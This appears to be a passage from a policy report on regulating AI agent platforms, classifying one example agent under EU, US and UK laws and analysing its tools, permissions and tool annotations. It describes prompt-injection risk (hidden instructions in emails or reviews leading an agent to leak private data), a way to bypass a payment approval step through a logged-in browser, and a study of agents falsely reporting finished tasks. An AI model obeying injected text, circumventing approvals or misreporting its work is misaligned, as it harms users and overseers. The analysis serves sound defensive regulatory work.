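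They compare AI companies to banks rather than drug companies. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does later. A company-wide duty can also cover problems that no product test would detect, such as poor protection against theft or sabotage by an employee. And it removes some disputes about definitions, because a developer that must report dangerous new capabilities at regular intervals cannot avoid doing so by arguing that it has only updated an old model.

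A company could not avoid such a law by changing a product's name or specifications, so it might instead try to divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic, for instance by treating companies under common control as one. They expect the tactic to be obvious in an industry with so few companies at the frontier.

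In finance, the main alternative to regulating companies is regulating activities. *Regulating big techs in finance* (Carstens, Claessens and colleagues, 2021) describes existing financial regulation as activity-based, because companies need licences for specific lines of business. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022) defines activity-based rules as those that constrain one activity on its own, and entity-based rules as those that constrain a combination of activities within one company. A technical standard for payments is activity-based. A bank's minimum capital requirement is entity-based, because it depends on both how the bank funds itself and what it lends.

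By that definition, a law that applied only to large companies but regulated only their payments would still be activity-based. Ball and Ramakrishnan are mainly concerned with which companies a law covers, so the financial debate supports their proposal only in part. It does support the idea that some risks come from combining activities. For example, a company that supplies a model, stores customers' passwords and runs their agents could cause more damage by failing than three separate companies each doing one of those things. Borio and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better and that regulators can use both together.

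Koonin (2026) reports that laws in California and New York placing transparency and safety duties on frontier AI developers took effect in 2026. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, similar to FINRA for securities brokers. The new organisation's rules would bind all frontier developers, who could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court.

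The approach is weakest for small suppliers. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately exclude small companies, to protect start-ups and save regulators' time, and admit they have no very good answer to serious risks from systems behind the frontier. Their spending test would also miss most companies that build agents on rented models, since these companies don't need to spend much on developing AI. A supplier with five employees could store the passwords of a million users without spending anywhere near $1 billion.

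Open-source software is an even harder case. Atkinson (2025) argues that open-source developers of generative AI should meet the same legal and ethical standards as everyone else. A spending test would formally satisfy that principle, because it would treat open-source and closed companies with the same budget alike. But many open-source tools are made by volunteers who have no budget or legal entity and cannot recall copies that other people are running. For those tools, a regulator would have to place the duty on whoever runs the software for others, and would again have to decide which services the law should cover.

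## Classifying one agent platform by each test

The example platform gives an agent six tools: a web browser with logged-in sessions, an email account, code execution with network access, a file store, a payment card with a $500 limit per purchase, and the ability to start sub-agents. Suppose its provider sells it first as a travel assistant, then as a recruitment assistant, and finally as a trading assistant. Renaming the product clearly changes the result under the EU AI Act and may change it under US broker rules. Under the other six tests, all three products get the same result, though some of those results are uncertain. A list of what the agent can do is harder to manipulate than a name, but the list also changes over time, and for a very general agent it includes almost everything.

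### Three labels and eight tests

In the table's examples, the provider changes only the platform's name, manual and advertising, while the code, tools and permissions stay the same. To trade, a customer logs in to a broker's website through the agent's browser.

| Test | Travel | Recruitment | Trading | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Yes | Probably not | The provider's documents |
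| US money transmission | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Whether the provider holds customers' money |
| US broker rules | No | No | Possibly | Who chooses the trades, and how the provider earns money |
| US controls on AI chips | No | No | No | Nothing, since the platform is software |
| Controls on hacking tools | No | No | No | New features for controlling intrusion software |
| US copyright, contributory liability | No | No | No | Evidence that the provider promoted infringement |
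| UK Online Safety Act | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Whether the platform counts as a search service, or lets users share content |
| AI AGENT Act (US bill) | Depends on the website | Depends on the website | Depends on the website | Whether the agent represents a user on a very large platform |

The recruitment assistant is high-risk under the AI Act because its documents name a listed use. The travel assistant avoids this classification only if its documents consistently describe a narrow purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies a finance agent as high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness, whereas investment advice brings in MiFID II, the EU's law on investment services. The trading assistant may therefore have lighter duties under the AI Act than an agent that sorts CVs, even though it could lose a customer's savings. Financial law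 would still apply to it.

Adding an approval button would not change whether the recruitment assistant is high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect this classification because it does not change a system's purpose.

Some EU duties apply under all three names. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) explains that since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that communicates only with another machine does not need to give this notice. The travel assistant would need to give it when chatting with a hotel receptionist, but not when it contacts the hotel's booking software.

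The change of name matters less under US broker rules, because the browser could already place trades when the product was a travel assistant. But a travel company is hardly in the business of trading securities just because one customer uses its agent that way. If the provider recruits investors, charges a fee per trade and lets the agent choose the shares, it is doing several things that brokers do, and the new name is then evidence that its business has changed.

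It is unclear whether the platform's provider is a money transmitter, because FinCEN wrote its four questions about control for cryptocurrency wallets. The answer depends on how customers pay, whatever the provider calls the product. If a hotel charges the customer's own card, the provider probably never accepts any money. If customers pay in advance and the provider spends the balance for them, the provider looks much more like a transmitter.

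In the UK, the agent is hard to classify because it compares fares or job candidates across several websites. A chatbot that searches multiple websites can count as a search service, but it is less clear whether an agent counts as one if it searches only to book something.

### The supplier, the orchestration layer and the platform

Three companies might supply the parts of this product. One sells tool APIs for payments and email, another sells the orchestration software, and the third combines them into the platform.

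| Test | Tool API supplier | Orchestration supplier | Platform provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, recruitment version | Must agree in writing to give the provider information and technical access | Same as the tool supplier | Has all the duties of a high-risk provider |
| US money transmission | Likely to be covered if its payment API takes in customers' money and sends it on | Probably not covered, unless it can spend customers' money alone | Unclear |
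| US broker rules, trading version | Possibly covered if its API routes orders | Unclear | Possibly covered |
| US copyright | Lawful uses protect it from contributory liability | Same | Same, but it may be vicariously liable if it can supervise users and profits directly from infringement |
| AI AGENT Act (US bill) | Not covered, because it represents no user | Probably not covered | Covered when its agent represents a user on a very large platform |

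The payment supplier's position is the easiest to determine, and it stays the same whatever the platform's provider calls the product. The email supplier's position under the AI Act does change, because the supplier needs a written agreement only for the recruitment version.

The orchestration supplier has few duties of its own, even though its software has a lot of control over the agent. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) describes software in this layer that can allow, rewrite or block a proposed action.

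This matters little when the platform's provider builds its own orchestration layer, as most companies in Staufer and colleagues' index did, because the same company is then responsible for both. But a small company might build its platform on free orchestration software that volunteers maintain. The AI Act exempts the volunteers from the duty to help the provider, so the company would have to understand and test the software itself.

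### An affordance inventory

An affordance inventory lists what an agent can do with its current permissions. Sharma and Shah recommend recording each tool's version, side effects, required permissions, rate limits and audit requirements. Knowing whether anyone can undo the tool's actions and whose credentials the tool uses would also help a regulator. The inventory below uses invented settings where the example did not specify them.

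| Tool | What it can change | Can anyone undo it? | Whose credentials? | Limits | Does a person approve each act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser with logged-in sessions | Anything the user can change on those websites | Depends on the website | The user's | The user's own rights on each website | No |
| Email account | Sends, moves and deletes messages | Usually for deleted messages, rarely for sent ones | The user's | None | No |
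| Code execution with network access | Files in its workspace, and outside systems it can reach | Sometimes | The platform's, and any keys in the files | One hour per program | No |
| File store | Creates, edits and deletes files | Yes, for 30 days | The user's | 50 gigabytes | No |
| Payment card | Spends money | Sometimes, through a refund | The user's, in the credential store | $500 per purchase, with no total | Yes |
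| Sub-agents | Start further work with the same tools | A user can stop them but not undo their actions | The same as the main agent's | None | No |

The inventory shows a way around the payment card's approval step, although the card seems to be under the tightest control. If the user is logged in to a shop that has saved their card details, the agent can buy something through the browser without using the payment tool. The card's limit is also weaker than it looks, because a user who approves twenty purchases of $499 without keeping count has spent $9,980.

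The inventory also identifies permissions the agent does not need. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises a user's email. It needs to read messages but not to send or delete them, so the email tool should not offer those functions to the model. Instructing the model not to delete anything is not a security control, because the model may fail to follow the instruction or may follow a contrary one hidden in a message.

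Checking the records afterwards may not be enough for acts that can't be undone. Nannini and colleagues suggest asking for approval beforehand when the remaining risk would otherwise be unacceptable. To limit delays, the software would pause only the steps that depend on the answer. For example, an AI travel agent could continue to compare trains while it waited for permission to pay for a hotel.

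### Why tools need rating together

Each tool is either in a combination or not, so *n* tools give 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, excluding the empty one. The platform's six tools give 63. If the provider added a connector to a brokerage, the seven tools would give 127, which is 64 more.

A few patterns account for much of the danger, so nobody has to study each combination separately. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, discusses one that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". It combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three may follow a stranger's hidden instructions and send out the user's private data.

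On the example platform, the email account and the logged-in browser each provide all three abilities in the trifecta. Code execution with network access lets the agent read untrusted content and communicate externally, and the file store gives it access to private data. If the payment card and sub-agents add none of the three abilities, 52 of the 63 possible combinations of the six components provide all three. Of these, 48 include the browser, the email account or both, and the other four combine code execution with the file store.

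If the provider restricts permissions by making the email account read-only, logging the browser out of every website and disconnecting code execution from the network, only 24 combinations include all three abilities. These combine the browser with the email account, the file store or both. The provider could reduce the danger further by limiting the browser to a list of travel websites, though a hotel review on one of them might still contain a hidden instruction.

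Rating each tool separately would miss this risk. The file store sends nothing to strangers and the logged-out browser has no private data, so both might receive a low risk rating, yet together they could leak a passport scan. Hungerford and colleagues point out that users often combine tools from several servers in one session. The maker of a single tool therefore cannot determine how risky a session will be.

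Regulators could instead require rules about sequences of actions. Paduraru and colleagues propose machine-checkable conditions for a whole run, such as a verification step before any tool call with side effects. A similar condition could require approval for outgoing messages once the agent has read anything from outside. The proposal is promising, but they have not yet reported a full empirical study. Nannini and colleagues also cite a survey of attacks on agents, which found that current defences reduce individual failures but do not stop a compromise of one tool from spreading to others.

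### How affordances change

Affordances are more stable than product names, but they can still change. The example platform's inventory of affordances could become wrong in several ways even if the provider changed none of its own code.

New tools can appear while an agent is running, because a Model Context Protocol server can change its list of tools. The server should notify clients that have asked for such notices, but other clients may continue to use an old list. The protocol's July 2026 revision requires each list to come with a hint about how long a client may reuse it (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). In one example from the specification, that period is five minutes.

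The same revision makes auditing somewhat easier because it no longer allows the list to differ between connections. An auditor with the same authorization as a customer should therefore receive the same list at any given time. Sharma and Shah would go further and require the platform to classify each newly discovered tool and set its permissions before an agent could use it.

A new model can also do more with the same tools. An older model might stop halfway through a long visa application, while its replacement finishes the form and pays the fee. An inventory of tools and permissions would be identical for both, so a regulator would have to test the agent to find the difference.

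Users change affordances too, by raising a spending limit, connecting a calendar or logging in to their bank. The AAIF recommends that companies reconsider an agent's classification whenever they change its model, instructions, tools, permissions or intended users. It gives the example of an agent that summarises documents until someone connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants, which changes both its affordances and its purpose.

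EU law is not yet clear about many such changes. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the high-risk rules cover some systems that were on the market before a cut-off date only if their designs later change significantly. If a customer adds a connector unknown to the original provider, it is debatable whether the design has changed at all. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements.

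An inventory of what an agent can do is accurate only for a particular account, model and set of permissions at a particular time. It is still more useful than a product name, because a new connector or a higher limit changes what the agent can do and normally leaves a record on the platform. Legislators could require a new assessment after specified events, such as an agent gaining the ability to send messages or spend money. This would miss improvements in the model, which would need periodic tests.

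### Safety labels from the tool's maker

Regulators might try to fill in the inventory from labels that tools already have. The Model Context Protocol lets a server attach four safety hints to each tool, indicating whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes may be destructive, whether an agent can safely repeat a call, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world.

The tool's maker writes these hints, so a server could describe a tool as read-only even though it deletes files. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires clients to treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but it lets each client decide which servers to trust. Hungerford and colleagues report that most clients trust any server the user has chosen to install. The specification also warns that tools amount to arbitrary code execution and says that the protocol cannot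 enforce its own safety principles.

If a law based a supplier's duties on these hints, suppliers could use relabelling again. The supplier of a payment tool could label it "read-only" as easily as a platform's provider could write "travel assistant". Hungerford and colleagues recommend relying for real guarantees on controls such as network restrictions and sandboxes, which confine a program to an isolated environment.

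The hints could still be useful if someone checked them. *Tool Annotations Are Becoming the Risk Vocabulary for Agentic Systems*, from the software vendor Stacklok, suggests that a curated registry could inspect each server's source code to confirm that its hints are accurate. This would work best for code that the user runs, because a company that hosts its own server could publish one version for inspection and run another, or change the code after the inspection.

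Legislators could also copy the protocol's cautious defaults. Under these, a client should assume that a tool without hints can make destructive changes and interact with the outside world. A similar legal presumption would give suppliers a reason to provide evidence that their tools are safer. It would also help users who never change their settings. For example, only about 17% of users of GitHub's tools have turned on the read-only mode.

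### When an agent can operate any program

The strongest objection to regulating affordances is that regulators could not use them to identify the dangerous products among agents that can use a computer much as a person does. An agent with a screen, a keyboard and a mouse pointer can operate almost any program, so it could book a flight, reject a job applicant, buy shares or delete a database. Its inventory would include nearly everything, and so would those of its competitors. A law covering every product that can send messages and spend money would apply to all of them.

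One answer is to look at the permissions an agent has in practice rather than what its software could do. The two accounts in this table use the same platform and model.

| Setting | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | Twenty travel websites | Any website |
| Email | Read only | Read, and send to anyone |
| Spending | $500 a month in total | $500 per purchase, with no total |
| Code execution | No network access | Full network access |
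| Approval | Before each payment | None |

Account B can do much more harm, even though both accounts have the same capabilities, meaning what the software could do with enough access. A rule based only on capability would treat them alike, but a rule based on permissions could impose stricter duties on B and would also reward the provider for offering safer settings.

These settings count only if software outside the model enforces them. If the law considered only default settings, a platform sold with every permission switched off would look harmless, even if the provider then showed each new customer a large button marked "allow everything". It would be better to consider the permissions customers actually grant, and to hold the provider responsible for how it asks for them. The provider would then have to monitor those settings, which is easier for a company that hosts its platform than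 for one that sells software for customers to run themselves.

A rule about permissions would also miss some serious harms. A program that ranks job applicants needs only to read CVs and write a list. It has fewer permissions than Account A, yet it could unfairly exclude thousands of people. Its danger depends on how an employer uses the list, which a regulator couldn't learn from the program's spending limits or network restrictions.

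### Who could check the permissions

For a hosted platform, an authority could open a test account, try to exceed its limits and compare the results with the provider's records. With open-source software, anyone can read the code to learn which settings are available, but not which ones a particular person has chosen. That person can also delete the approval step.

Reading the code is still worthwhile. Hu found that several of the 70 projects, nearly all of them open source, seemed to let agents start long chains of sub-agents but contained limits that prevented this. Hu also found that about 40% of the projects kept no record of security events and only 5% kept records designed to reveal tampering, so an inspector might find little evidence afterwards. In 17% of the projects, tools ran directly on the user's computer with no isolation.

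Outside companies can enforce some permissions themselves, and these controls would still work if the user rewrote the orchestration layer. For example, a card issuer can refuse a purchase above $500, an email service can issue a read-only token, and a cloud company can block network traffic.

Records from these companies may also be more reliable than an agent's own reports. Nannini and colleagues describe a study in which some deployed agents reported completing a task when the system's state showed they had not.

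This approach fails when an agent runs on the user's own computer with the user's own passwords, because the email service cannot easily tell the agent's messages from the user's. A regulator could inspect a business that runs open-source agents for its customers, but could not realistically check every hobbyist's laptop. For hobbyists, the law would probably have to rely on limits set by banks and other services and on liability after something goes wrong.

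### Three ways to combine the tests

A legislator could base the law on purpose, on mechanism, or on a combination of the two. In a combined law, mechanism would determine which products are covered, and purpose and actual use would determine how strict the duties are. The basic duties might be to keep records, enforce limits outside the model and ask for approval before irreversible actions. In the table, the mechanism-based rules are assumed to cover agents that can spend money or send messages.

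| Situation | Purpose only | Mechanism only | Mechanism for scope, purpose and use for duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant with all six tools | No special duties | The same duties as any platform with these tools | Basic duties |
| Recruitment assistant with the same tools | Heavy duties | The same duties as the travel assistant | Basic duties, plus testing for discrimination |
| The provider renames the recruitment assistant, but customers still hire with it | The provider may lose its heavy duties | No change | The basic duties remain, and the records may justify keeping the others |
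| An employer uses the travel assistant to rank applicants | The employer may take on heavy duties | No change | The provider keeps its basic duties, and the employer must test for discrimination |
| A program that only reads CVs and ranks them | Heavy duties | No duties | No duties, unless a separate purpose-based law applies |

A law based only on purpose would impose the fewest unnecessary costs, and authorities could start from the provider's documents without examining its software. Such a law can also take some account of safeguards. EPD's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026), from a network of democracy organisations, quotes an example in the Commission's draft that excludes general-purpose systems from the election category if they "offer sufficient safeguards" against influencing electoral processes. But a law based on purpose does little about risks that are the same whatever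 the stated purpose, such as hidden instructions.

A law based only on mechanism would deal with those risks better, and a provider could not escape it by rewriting the manual. But it would give every covered platform the same duties. Travel companies would pay for discrimination tests they didn't need if the law required them, and recruitment companies could skip tests that mattered if it didn't. The program that only ranks CVs would have no duties.

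Providers would gain less from relabelling under the combined design, because a provider that renamed its product would still have to keep records. An authority could use those records to check whether customers were still ranking applicants. The AI Act already uses both approaches, but it mostly applies one to systems and the other to models. The combined design would apply both to the same platform.

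This would cost more than a law based only on purpose. Every travel assistant with these tools would need records and approval steps, including many that would never have harmed anyone. Companies and authorities could also disagree about whether the platform was covered and about what its customers were doing with it. The records would contain private information about users' travel, purchases and correspondence, so the law would need to limit how long providers kept them and who could read them.

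The combined design would also need a separate purpose-based law for products such as the CV-ranking program. In the EU, the AI Act's high-risk rules could fill that role. In a country without such a law, legislators would have to write one or leave these products uncovered.

Nannini and colleagues note that the provider of a general platform may have to choose between restricting its uses and preparing for the strictest rules that might foreseeably apply. Under the combined design, the provider could instead meet the basic duties and give customers the information they need to meet any others. This would work reasonably well for a large employer with its own lawyers and engineers. A small shop that used the platform to hire one assistant would probably need the provider to do most of the testing.
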